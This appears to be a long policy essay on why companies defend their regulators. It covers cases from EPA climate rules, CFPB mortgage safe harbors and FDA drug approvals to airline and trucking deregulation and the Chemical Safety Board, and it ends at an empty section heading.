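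Carmakers and fossil fuel groups almost unanimously welcomed the end of the Biden-era vehicle standards, according to *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits* (Chemnick, Cama and Lee, 2025). Many hinted at legal worries about repealing the endangerment finding itself, though some were confident that it would not lead to a surge in lawsuits. Kranz and colleagues, who work at a Harvard program critical of the repeal, conclude that industry largely had not called for it, citing comments from Ford, truck and engine makers, airlines and others. The two accounts are compatible, since a carmaker can want looser standards and still want the EPA to keep the power to set them.

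### Where the repeal and the lawsuits stand

The EPA issued the final repeal for vehicles on February 12, 2026. The agency relied mainly on legal arguments and dropped an earlier one that climate science was too uncertain. It now reads the relevant section of the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, which would exclude greenhouse gases.

This reasoning is riskier for utilities than an ordinary decision to regulate less. *American Electric Power* protects them from federal nuisance claims as long as Congress has given the EPA authority over their emissions, whether or not the agency uses it. The agency now argues that it has no such authority over vehicles. If the courts agree and apply the same reasoning to power plants, the utilities may lose that protection. They keep it if the courts reject the argument, so a defeat for the EPA could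 help companies the agency meant to relieve.

The agency also holds that federal law still preempts state rules and lawsuits over vehicle emissions, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations, Rescinds Endangerment Finding* notes. It is awkward to argue that a statute doesn't cover greenhouse gases but still stops the states from dealing with them. The argument has some basis, because the ban on state car standards is a separate clause that doesn't mention whether the EPA has acted. But Kranz and colleagues expect the government to have trouble reconciling its positions.

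The challengers include 24 states, health and environmental groups, and a trade association for electric vehicle companies, according to a timeline kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Their cases are before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April 2026, the environmental groups asked the court to wait 90 days before setting a briefing schedule so that the EPA could reconsider (E&E News, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). The litigation was still pending on November 19 (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

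The EPA's final rule was only a partial repeal for power plants, which is closer, at least in scope, to what the utilities had requested than the full repeal the agency had preferred. Health and environmental groups challenged the rule in September, and a coalition of states and local governments did the same on October 1.

Oil companies have asked the Supreme Court to close off state claims too. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil under state law for damage they attribute to climate change. More than two dozen similar cases may depend on the result (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026). At the argument on October 5, 2026, most justices seemed skeptical of Boulder's case, but Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to the EPA's withdrawal and wondered whether "nobody can sue at all" (Roll Call, *State climate suits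 face skeptical Supreme Court*, 2026). The Court will probably decide by the end of June 2027, though it could send the case back without settling the question because the Colorado courts have not yet issued a final judgment.

The companies' lawyer argued that both the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar such suits. A ruling on constitutional grounds would give oil companies protection that doesn't depend on the EPA, so they would have one less reason to defend its authority. Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September that would have the same effect by directly protecting fossil fuel companies from climate suits. The bills are unlikely to pass now that Democrats have won control of Congress.

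### How a mortgage rule becomes a safe harbor

Mortgage lenders rely on a federal agency for protection from lawsuits. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required them to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower can repay. A lender can't know in advance what a judge will consider reasonable. If the judge rules against the lender, the borrower can recover up to three years of interest and fees, plus other damages and legal costs. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 7%, the interest alone is about $62,000 over the first three years.

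The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the duty much more predictable by defining a "qualified mortgage", which can't have certain risky features or excessive fees. If the loan is also cheap enough, the law treats the lender as having complied, and the borrower can't argue otherwise. This protection is called a safe harbor. For a typical mortgage, the annual rate must be less than 1.5 percentage points above an average that the Bureau publishes every week. If the average is 6.5%, a loan at 7.9% qualifies for the safe harbor, but at 8.1% the lender gets only a presumption of compliance, which the borrower can try to rebut.

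In October 2022, in a case brought by a payday lenders' association, a federal appeals court ruled that the Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because it comes from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation. If the Supreme Court had agreed, the Bureau's past rules might have become invalid too.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, the home builders and the realtors filed a joint brief in May 2023 warning of "potentially catastrophic consequences" (National Mortgage Professional's *MBA, NAHB, NAR Warn Supreme Court Of Chaos If CFPB Ruled Unconstitutional* (2023)). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Housing market industry group urges Supreme Court to preserve CFPB's mortgage* (2023), they argued that lenders had relied on the safe harbor to make millions of loans that borrowers might not otherwise have got. They also pointed out that New York, California and Texas require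 lenders to show that they follow federal law, so uncertainty about federal rules would spread to the states.

Some of the alarm was probably exaggerated. Katten's *Mortgage Bankers Association File Amici Brief in CFPB Constitutionality Case* (2023) quotes the groups' prediction of a "wave of challenges" with "potentially crippling liability". But the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, protects a lender that followed a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection should have covered most claims under the act over past loans, but it would not have helped with new loans, which lenders would have had to make without knowing which rules applied.

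The mortgage groups were defending the rules more than the Bureau. According to MBA Newslink's *In Amici Brief to SCOTUS, MBA, Trade Groups Stress Importance of Mortgage*, they took no position on whether the Bureau's funding was constitutional. Some other industries wanted the Bureau closed. The mortgage groups could have accepted a ruling against its funding as long as the Court left their rules in place. In May 2024 the Court upheld the funding 7–2, so the rules stayed in place and the Court never had to decide whether they would survive a ruling against the funding.

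### Drug companies and the finality of approval

Drug companies have also gone to court to protect a decision by their regulator. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug that had been on the market since 2000. Hundreds of executives, including Pfizer chief executive Albert Bourla, signed an open letter asking for a reversal. A group of drug companies, executives and investors filed briefs supporting the FDA, and so did the trade group PhRMA.

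These briefs are good evidence because most of the companies behind them had no financial interest in mifepristone. The companies argued that if a judge could overrule the FDA's reading of the clinical evidence decades later, no approval would be secure, and investors would hesitate to pay for trials. A company spends years and often hundreds of millions of dollars to get an approval, so it wants that approval to last. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the doctors who brought it lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The Court did not decide how far judges may second-guess the FDA.

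Louisiana has since brought a narrower case against federal rules that let patients receive the drug by mail. The case was before the Supreme Court in May 2026 (KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026)) and then returned to a federal appeals court in New Orleans. There, the FDA and the drug's makers argued that restoring an in-person dispensing requirement would "threaten chaos" (Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*). At a hearing on September 9, 2026, the judges seemed to doubt that Louisiana had standing (Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone* (2026)). The makers' support for the FDA in this case is weaker evidence of a general motive than the earlier briefs, because the makers are defending their own sales.

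The FDA's approval of mifepristone has not protected sales of the drug from state abortion bans. GenBioPro, which makes a generic version, argued that federal drug law preempted West Virginia's ban, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in July 2025. The FDA is also reviewing the drug's safety, so even a company that persuades a court to defer to the agency's judgment could lose that protection if the agency reaches a different conclusion.

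### When a rule on the books is enough

A statute or an old decision may be enough to protect a company in court, whereas faster approvals require agency staff.

| Protection | If the agency kept its powers but lost its staff | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state standards for new cars | Would survive, though nobody could decide on new waivers | A new statute, or a ruling that the ban doesn't cover greenhouse gases |
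| Device approval under *Riegel* | Would survive for approved devices, but new ones could not get it | A new statute |
| Drug makers' defense under *Wyeth* | Would be harder to get, because nobody would be there to refuse a warning | A finding that the company could have strengthened its label |
| Displacement of federal climate suits | Would survive in principle | A ruling that the EPA has no authority over the emissions |
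| Mortgage safe harbor | Would survive for existing loans, but new ones need the weekly rate | A court striking down the rule |

This explains why industries ask for different things. Aircraft makers have pressed Congress about hiring authority and vacation rules at the FAA. The utilities' request was about the EPA's legal authority, and the mortgage groups' was about existing rules. Neither group needed its regulator to have a large enforcement staff to get legal protection, and a company with this motive might be content if Congress preserved the agency's powers while cutting its budget.

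However, the protection becomes less useful as products change. Medtronic can rely on an old approval only for the device that the FDA reviewed. If it makes a design change that affects safety, it needs further approval from the FDA, which must have the staff to grant it.

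## Keeping competitors out: airlines, truckers and the price of entry

A company that wants to compete with one of Medtronic's high-risk devices must first get FDA approval for its own. That obstacle benefits Medtronic, and an established firm might defend a regulator for that reason alone. Economists have studied this motive for more than fifty years. Their evidence is very good for a few industries, especially airlines and trucking, and much weaker for others.

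### Stigler's theory and Peltzman's amendment

George Stigler attacked the public-interest account of regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He began with the power to coerce, which governments have and companies do not. He listed four things an industry may want from that power: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

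Stigler argued that an industry would prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it. His example was the federal limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his estimate, $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery, whereas the quotas went to the companies already in business.

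Stigler did not think companies got everything they wanted from regulation. Politics gives small firms more influence than the market does, so the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%. Regulatory procedure also causes expensive delays and gives outsiders a say. A railroad that wanted to abandon an unprofitable line, for example, had to deal with the towns along it.

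Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built these limits into the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support from both the industry and consumers, who also vote. Raising the price gains support from the industry but loses it among consumers, so the regulator stops when a further increase would lose as much support as it gained.

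As an invented example, suppose a product costs 20 to make and buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*. The industry's profit is

(*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*)

which is highest, at 1,600, when the price is 60. Now suppose that the regulator cares two and a half times as much about a dollar of industry profit as about a dollar of benefit to consumers. Even this very friendly regulator chooses a price of 50. The industry loses 100 in profit compared with its ideal, while consumers gain 450. Close to the monopoly price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing, so a regulator who cares about consumers at all will make one.

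An industry can therefore complain about its regulator every year and still be much better off with it than without it. Peltzman's version is easier to believe than Stigler's claim that industries, "as a rule", acquire regulation for their own benefit. A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

### A closed door and an expensive one

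An overseer can keep competitors out directly, by refusing them a license, or indirectly, through rules that have a fixed cost of compliance. If complying with a rule costs $50 million no matter how many units a company sells, a company that sells 10 million units pays $5 a unit and a company that sells 500,000 pays $100.

The large company may still be worse off under the rule. Suppose both companies made $60 on each unit before it took effect. The small one would now lose $40 on every sale, so it closes. If all its customers switch to the large company, the large company earns an extra $30 million in profit, but the rule has cost it $50 million. It comes out ahead only if a second small rival also closes, or if weaker competition lets it raise its price by about $2. A dominant company with one tiny competitor would do better not to lobby for the rule.

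A tax of $5 on every unit wouldn't give the large company an advantage in cost per unit, so Macedoni and Weinberger, two economists who study corporate lobbying, expect firms of every size to resist it. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard argues that a company may support a climate rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. The advantage may come from cleaner equipment rather than size, so a small company can have this motive too.

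Safety rules can keep competitors out even when they do more good than harm. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Peltzman's later view that large, established firms can bear the expense of proving safety and effectiveness to the FDA far better than small innovators can. He has the same concern about the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But these barriers are a side effect of rules that also protect patients or depositors. That justification is missing when an agency refuses a license because the market has enough sellers, which is how American airlines were protected for forty years.

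### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required every airline flying between states to hold a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" for its routes. Airlines that had operated between May 14 and August 22 of that year got theirs automatically under a "grandfather clause", and sixteen airlines held route authority this way. Everyone else had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to grant them one. The CAB also set fares and could approve mergers.

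Between 1938 and the mid-1970s, the Board refused nearly one hundred applications for new service. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had not allowed any new trunk lines (airlines on the main long-distance routes) since its creation. It did admit some small "feeder" airlines for short routes with few passengers, but this took much persuasion and political influence, according to *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984), an essay from FEE, a free-market foundation.

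Fares in California give a rough measure of what the protection cost passengers. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within the state, so it didn't need the Board's permission. It entered the San Francisco to Los Angeles route with fares less than half those of TWA, Western and United. In 1974 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that this trip cost half as much as the one from New York to Washington, which is about the same distance. Differences in weather and traffic might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

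The airlines could not keep most of the extra money. The Board didn't let them compete on price, so they competed on service, with better meals and more flights, until by the early 1970s about half their seats were empty. Unions won higher wages because managers expected the Board to approve fares that covered them. FEE adds that aircraft manufacturers also gained, because airlines bought more planes than they needed. Most manufacturers opposed deregulation to protect their sales, although the Board neither certified their products nor kept out their competitors.

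In 1975 President Gerald Ford proposed a bill to deregulate the airlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board. Most airlines opposed deregulation. Airline officials testified that it would make Eastern, Pan American and Trans World insolvent within months. An industry spokesman said the airlines wanted more flexibility to change prices but not the freedom to change routes. This request is better evidence of their motive than the forecast of insolvency, because it shows they would accept less control over fares as long as the Board still decided who could fly where.

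They lost when President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on October 24, 1978, and the Board closed on December 31, 1984. Navasarkian, in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, a history for the Law Library of Congress, notes that the act did not change the government's role in safety. The FAA kept certifying aircraft and pilots. Congress could remove the barrier to entry and keep the safety regulator because it had given the two jobs to different agencies.

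### Why United broke ranks

United Airlines broke with the other airlines in September 1976, blaming the Board for the industry's instability and saying it did not fear deregulation. Hughes Airwest and Continental had joined it by June 1977. FEE says the reason for the change is uncertain, but suggests that the airlines had little left to lose because empty seats and high wages had consumed the profits that regulation was supposed to protect.

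That may be true, but it can't explain why United moved first, because every airline had the same problem. The better explanation is probably that a route license also restricts the companies that hold one. United was protected on its own routes but shut out of Delta's. The Board's value to an airline was therefore the profit it protected on that airline's existing routes, minus the profit the airline could have earned on routes it couldn't enter.

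United had a lot to gain from open routes because it was the biggest domestic airline, and the Civil Aeronautics Board tended to give new routes to weaker carriers so that they could catch up. According to Navasarkian, Continental sued the Board after waiting eight years for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego. Airlines with the money and ambition to expand had more to gain from open routes than those struggling to fill the planes they had.

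United may also have decided that reform was coming anyway and that helping to write the law was better than fighting it. These two reasons are hard to separate using the public record. Either way, United stopped supporting the Board when keeping rivals out was no longer worth the limits on its own routes.

The airline industry now praises the deregulation law it fought. *40 Years Later* (2018), from the trade group Airlines for America, calls the effect of deregulation on the industry "immensely positive". But the trade group represents the airlines that survived. Eastern and Pan American shut down in 1991, and American Airlines took over TWA in 2001. Those three airlines were right to fear deregulation, although the witnesses of 1975 were wrong about the timing.

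### How the railroads used their commission against trucks

When trucks began to take over short-distance freight in the 1920s, railroads first turned to the states for help. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so could compete with the train.

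Stigler compared truck weight limits in all 48 states. He found stricter limits where the average railroad haul was short, which is where trucks most threatened the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. A legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, but it is harder to explain the link with railroad hauls that way.

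The railroads then asked Congress to put truckers under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1932 the Commission reported that hardly anyone wanted regulation to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, which wanted "minimum rather than maximum charges". This suggests they were trying to limit competition rather than protect the public, since minimum charges would limit how far truckers could undercut them.

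Most truckers opposed the bill. According to Huntington, the American Trucking Associations accepted it only after being assured that a bureau of the Commission independent of the ones that handled railroads would enforce the law. The Commission later went back on this. Farm organizations and most industrial shippers also objected, but the Motor Carrier Act passed in 1935. Five years later Congress put barges and other inland shipping under the Commission too, again at the railroads' urging.

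By then the railroads were the ICC's great defenders. In 1950 President Harry Truman sent Congress plans to strengthen the chairmen of several regulatory commissions and have the president appoint them. The plans were almost identical, but railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate committee singled out the ICC plan for rejection. Senators gave the railroads the main credit for the committee's decision. The full Senate then rejected the plan by 66 to 13. Huntington wrote that five other commissions succumbed to reorganization, but according to his own footnote, the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, by the much narrower margin of 50 to 23.

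While the railroads defended the ICC's independence, they urged Congress to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, and give its functions to the ICC. They wanted the ICC to be powerful so that it could control competing trucks, barges and airplanes.

### When truckers and railroads changed sides

Truckers changed their minds about the ICC once they were licensed. Existing carriers had received licenses under another grandfather clause, while a newcomer had to show that its service was necessary. Between 1940 and 1980, according to Econlib, if a licensed trucker said it would like to carry the goods, the Commission gave it the chance and turned the newcomer away, even if nobody was yet offering the service. From 1948 truckers could also agree on rates without breaking antitrust law.

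By the 1970s the two industries had switched positions on regulation. Railroads campaigned for deregulation, and the licensed truckers and their drivers' union, the Teamsters, campaigned against it. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, a survey by the economist Nancy Rose (1988), shows why. The Commission kept competitors out of trucking, whose larger firms were quite profitable. For railroads, it mostly controlled their maximum rates and whether they could merge or abandon a line. The railroads' share of freight between cities had fallen from 61% in 1940 to 35% in 1978, and their average return on shareholders' money in the early 1970s was 2.2%.

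Not all truckers joined them. Reform had support from drivers who owned a single truck and could not get into regulated markets, carriers that worked under contract for particular shippers, and companies that hauled their own goods. This split made it impossible for the American Trucking Associations to unite against every reform bill. The entry motive predicts such a split, because the barrier protected the firms that wanted to keep it.

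In 1978 the Commission itself, with new members appointed by Ford and Carter, began to let competitors in. The licensed truckers fought the change at its hearings, lobbied Congress and sued the Commission. This is the clearest sign that they had defended the agency because it kept competitors out.

### The price of a trucking license

In trucking, unlike in most of these cases, the barrier to entry had a market price. The Commission seldom gave newcomers permission to compete on an established route, so the practical way to enter was to buy the "operating rights" of a company that already had permission. Unlike trucks or depots, which would be useful under any system, these rights had value only because other people could not get them.

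Kafoglis, in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, explains the price with a simple calculation. Suppose a trucker would be satisfied with a 10% return, but the Commission's rates allow 12%. On an investment of $80,000, the trucker earns $1,600 a year more than necessary. A buyer who also wants 10% would pay

$1,600 ÷ 0.10 = $16,000

for the right to go on earning it. If anyone could enter, new truckers would cut their rates until the extra $1,600 disappeared, and the right would be worthless.

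In 1976 Associated Transport, a bankrupt trucking company, auctioned operating rights for $20.6 million that it had carried on its books at $976,000. The American Trucking Associations described operating rights as the industry's "most important asset".

The Commission replied that entry was easy because it approved more than 80% of applications. Kafoglis answers that most approvals were for narrow requests that no existing trucker had contested, such as permission to serve one new factory. Lawyers presumably advised many other truckers not to apply.

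Moore (1983), in *Rail and Truck Reform*, collected sale prices from the trade press and adjusted them to 1982 dollars.

| Year | Sales in the sample | Average price of operating rights |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | $398,000 |
| 1976 | 17 | $579,000 |
| 1977 | 28 | $531,000 |
| 1978 | 25 | $370,000 |
| 1979 | 24 | $55,000 |
| 1980 | 4 | $171,000 |
| 1981–82 | Very few | Negligible |

The 1980 average means little because it comes from four sales. The important drop in license prices came in 1979, a year before Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which made entry much easier. Buyers had seen that the Commission was already granting new licenses, so they stopped paying for old ones. The 1935 law was still in force, so the licenses' value had come from how commissioners applied it. The 1980 act codified most of the Commission's changes and limited some of them, after senators complained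 that the Commission had exceeded its authority.

Share prices provide similar evidence. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, measured how trucking companies' shares reacted to news of deregulation, and found that expected profits fell by 8% to 19% of the companies' total value. Drivers had also shared in the gains from the barrier. Union drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers before deregulation, and Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that the difference then fell to less than 30%. She estimated the drivers' losses at $950 million to $1.6 billion a year.

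New companies entered the industry as soon as they could. The number of interstate trucking firms grew from about 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985, and average rates fell by nearly 20% after inflation. The Commission had less and less to do, and Congress abolished it at the end of 1995, 108 years after creating it.

### Why the protected industries lost

Truckers and most airlines lost their regulators, which is hard to explain if industries control the agencies that regulate them. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, a chapter on how economic ideas changed transportation, concludes that this theory of industry control explains the deregulation of railroads and air cargo, where the companies wanted it, but not the deregulation of passenger airlines and trucking.

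The theory could still hold for airlines if they had little left to defend, which is plausible because they had lost much of their advantage by flying half-empty planes. This explanation fails for trucking, because a company that expects to lose up to 19% of its value has a strong reason to fight. Others credit reformers. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes a well-known account in which economists supplied the arguments, politicians held hearings that embarrassed the agencies, and presidents appointed commissioners who wanted change. That account fits trucking well, since the Commission began opening the industry before Congress acted.

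In 1989 Peltzman reconsidered the theory in light of these events. His own model allows for them, because it gives consumers some political influence, and that influence can grow. During the inflation of the 1970s, high fares and freight rates were an obvious target for politicians. But a theory that allows for either result is not much help in predicting when to expect one or the other. Although the companies failed to keep their regulators, the positions they took are better evidence of what they wanted than the outcome is, and those positions closely matched their interests.

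### Who pays to comply

Few American agencies today can refuse a license because a market already has enough sellers. If companies now use regulators to keep competitors out, they must do it mostly through compliance costs, so it matters whether those costs fall harder on small firms.

Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, used machine learning to extract cost estimates from federal rules issued between 1970 and 2018, mainly on subjects such as pollution and workplace safety. Small firms faced average costs of $9,093 per employee, and large firms $5,246. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by about 1.5% at its small firms and rose by about 1.4% at its large ones. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on industry concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend explains the result.

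Trebbi and Zhang found a different pattern in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which used data on companies' jobs from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much of the work consisted of complying with government rules. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the average firm spends between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, and that the share is highest for firms with around 500 employees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, medium-sized firms bear 47% more than small firms and 18% more than large ones, which means that large firms bear about 25% more than small ones.

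On these figures, the largest firms carry a heavier burden than the smallest, partly because many rules exempt small businesses or are less strict for them, and inspectors may give them less attention. A growing company loses these advantages before it is large enough to spread the fixed costs over many sales.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Singla includes the cost of equipment but relies on the agencies' own forecasts, and on a computer's estimate where an agency gave none. Trebbi and Zhang use the jobs companies actually paid for but leave out equipment, which is a large part of the cost of controlling pollution. Their evidence is probably the better guide to everyday paperwork. It also implies that a giant company using compliance costs against a competitor would do the most damage to a fast-growing company of a few hundred people,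 because the smallest firms may be exempt. The giant company would also have a reason to oppose raising the size limit for exemptions.

### What large firms lobby for

Two studies have examined whether large companies lobby this way. Singla classified firms' comments on proposed federal rules and found that large firms opposed regulation in general but supported rules that would hurt small firms. Macedoni and Weinberger analyzed more than 20,000 lobbying reports and found that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than one at the 25th. The difference was greatest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed.

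These are the best general figures available, and they show that firm size matters. They are weaker evidence of motive, because a lobbying report may show that a company supported a bill but not that it hoped to ruin a competitor. Macedoni and Weinberger checked whether large firms might instead be advertising their quality or improving their reputation, and the effect of size remained. But they had only rough measures of those motives, such as research spending and social responsibility ratings.

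Their opening example is Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law, which they present as a dominant company burdening its rivals, though the company's internal papers point more to worries about its public image. A statistical study would count Philip Morris as evidence for the entry motive whichever concern mattered more.

A company's attitude to exemptions can help show why it supports its regulator. Large drug companies, for example, have accepted the FDA's fee waivers for small businesses. If they mainly wanted the agency to keep newcomers out, they would prefer a high flat fee for everybody. The cost of clinical trials still keeps many small firms out, and large drug makers may be content with that, but they haven't been asking Congress for it.

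### Overseers that cannot shut anyone out

The wish to keep competitors out explains a good deal of firms' support for overseers that control licenses and prices. This motive should be weaker for a safety regulator that must approve any product that passes its tests, since a determined competitor can pass them too. It explains very little of firms' support for an investigation board, which can't refuse a license, set a minimum price or make anyone spend money.

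Such a board might recommend a costly safety measure, and another agency might turn the recommendation into a rule that small companies could not afford to follow. But this would be a slow and unreliable way for a large company to hurt a competitor, and the board could just as easily investigate the large company's own plant next.

The companies under the Chemical Safety Board are also unlikely to use this strategy. Macedoni and Weinberger found that among firms of similar size, those with a lot of money in specialized equipment tend to oppose regulation, because a new rule may force them to rebuild it. They give a chemical plant as an example.

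## Learning from accidents: the US Chemical Safety Board

Chemical companies have lobbied to save the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (the Chemical Safety Board) from closure. The motives found in other industries are mostly absent or weak here, so this is a good case for studying whether companies have a real interest in safety. But the Board is such a mild overseer that their support for it may be little evidence of that interest.

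### What the Board does

Congress created the Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. It has about 40 employees and had a budget of $14.4 million in fiscal 2025. After a deadly explosion or toxic release, it sends engineers to interview workers and managers, examine the equipment and read the maintenance records. They look for root causes, so they ask how a pipe failed and also why nobody had replaced it.

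Jordan Barab, a former senior official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, says the Board can examine human factors that OSHA can't, such as how exhausted the workers were and how well the company had trained them (quoted in Chemical Processing, *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog*). The Board also looks at management decisions, such as cuts to a safety program.

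An investigation usually takes six to 18 months. The Board then publishes a report with recommendations for the company, and often for trade associations and regulators. It turns many of its findings into animated videos that reconstruct the accident step by step. By early 2020 it had made 68 videos, with 6.4 million views in total.

The Board can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it can't fine a company or order it to change anything. After a fatal refinery fire in Ohio in 2022, OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP, while the Board investigated the fire and recommended that refineries have policies for managing chemical overflows (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, 2025).

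The Clean Air Act also bars anyone from using the Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. An injured worker's lawyer therefore can't read the report to a jury, but can still demand the same maintenance records from the company and question the same witnesses, using the public report as a guide. The rule makes it less risky for a company to cooperate, though some risk remains.

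### Six requests to close it

President Donald Trump's first budget blueprint, in March 2017, proposed ending the Board's $11 million in annual funding. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports five Trump budget requests to eliminate the Board up to January 2026. Congress granted none of them. Trump made a sixth request for fiscal 2027.

Congress kept funding the Board during Trump's first term. But according to Bloomberg Government, the Board got only one new member in those years and built up a backlog of investigations, some dating from 2016. It didn't clear the backlog until December 2023.

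The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 included only about $844,000 for the Board, to cover the cost of closing it. Chemistry World's *Government says CSB duplicates capabilities in other agencies* reports the White House's argument that the EPA and OSHA could already investigate chemical accidents. The White House also complained that the Board recommended policies it had no authority to create. The House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on January 23, 2026.

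President Trump's next budget again requested nothing for the Board, and the first House bill for fiscal 2027 offered $8 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On May 26, 2026, a storage tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington, releasing about 900,000 gallons of hot, caustic liquid used to make pulp. The accident killed 11 workers and injured 12. The Board sent a team, although its funding was guaranteed only until the end of September (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

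Eight days after the rupture, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment restoring the Board's full $14 million. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat on the committee who represents Longview, sponsored it. *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (Dake, 2026) reports that the amendment had support from both parties. The eleven deaths in her district probably influenced the committee more than lobbying by any trade association could have.

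The budget for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in mid-November. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) describes rival stopgap bills that would keep the Board at its 2026 funding level, one until December 4 and the other until December 11. The House sent a stopgap to the president in time to avoid a shutdown in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own full-year bill on November 12.

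Besides its money problems, the Board has only two members for its five seats. President Joe Biden nominated both, and their five-year terms, which began in early 2022, end in early 2027. Unless the president nominates successors and the Senate confirms them, the Board could soon have funding and investigators but nobody to approve their reports.

The White House now also objects that the Board is "an unconstitutional independent agency" because it limits the president's control of the executive branch. That objection is about who controls the Board and doesn't show that its work is unnecessary. The duplication argument is stronger, since several agencies do investigate the same accidents. In Longview, Washington State's labor department interviewed more than 70 witnesses and reviewed more than 40,000 documents. But the state was looking for violations of its rules, and an accident can have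 an important cause that no rule forbids. John Bresland, a former chairman of the Board, argues that the Board's job is instead to find the underlying causes and publish them for everyone.

### From no comment to lobbying

The industry was divided over the proposed closure of the Board in 2017. Chemistry World's *US chemistry groups join industry to warn against elimination of the Chemical Safety Board* reports that the National Association of Chemical Distributors had "serious concerns" and planned to ask Congress to keep funding the Board. The American Chemistry Council, whose members include ExxonMobil and 3M, declined to comment.

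Christine Todd Whitman, who led the EPA under President George W. Bush, thought the industry wanted the Board eliminated. She saw no reason for the proposal except that chemical companies dislike oversight, and she called it "the chemical industry winning another battle." The distributors' statement is evidence against her view, but the Council's silence was consistent with it.

The Council may have had other reasons for its silence. The Board's chairman had resigned in 2015 amid allegations of mismanagement, and some investigations had dragged on for years. The distributors said the agency was back on course, but the Council may have been less convinced, or it may not have wanted to quarrel with a new president over an $11 million agency.

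The Council had changed its position by early 2020, when its president, Chris Jahn, testified in the Senate in support of the Board. The change of leader may have helped, since Jahn had taken over in 2019 and had once led the distributors' association. The Board would soon have only one member. In the American Chemistry Council's summary of the hearing, *ACC’s Chris Jahn Testifies in Support of the Chemical Safety Board*, Jahn urges the administration to nominate "well-qualified industry and process safety experts". Such appointments would have helped the Board finish its reports, including those critical of the Council's own members, but could also have put people from the industry in charge of them.

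In June 2025 the Council told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the Board. Its statement began by thanking the president for trying to spend taxpayers' money wisely. This politeness suggests that the Council saw some risk in disagreeing with him, which makes its lobbying slightly better evidence than praise alone would be.

Whitman's reading doesn't fit what the Council did in 2020 and 2025, but it may still fit individual companies, particularly those under investigation.

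### Why companies don't publish their own accidents

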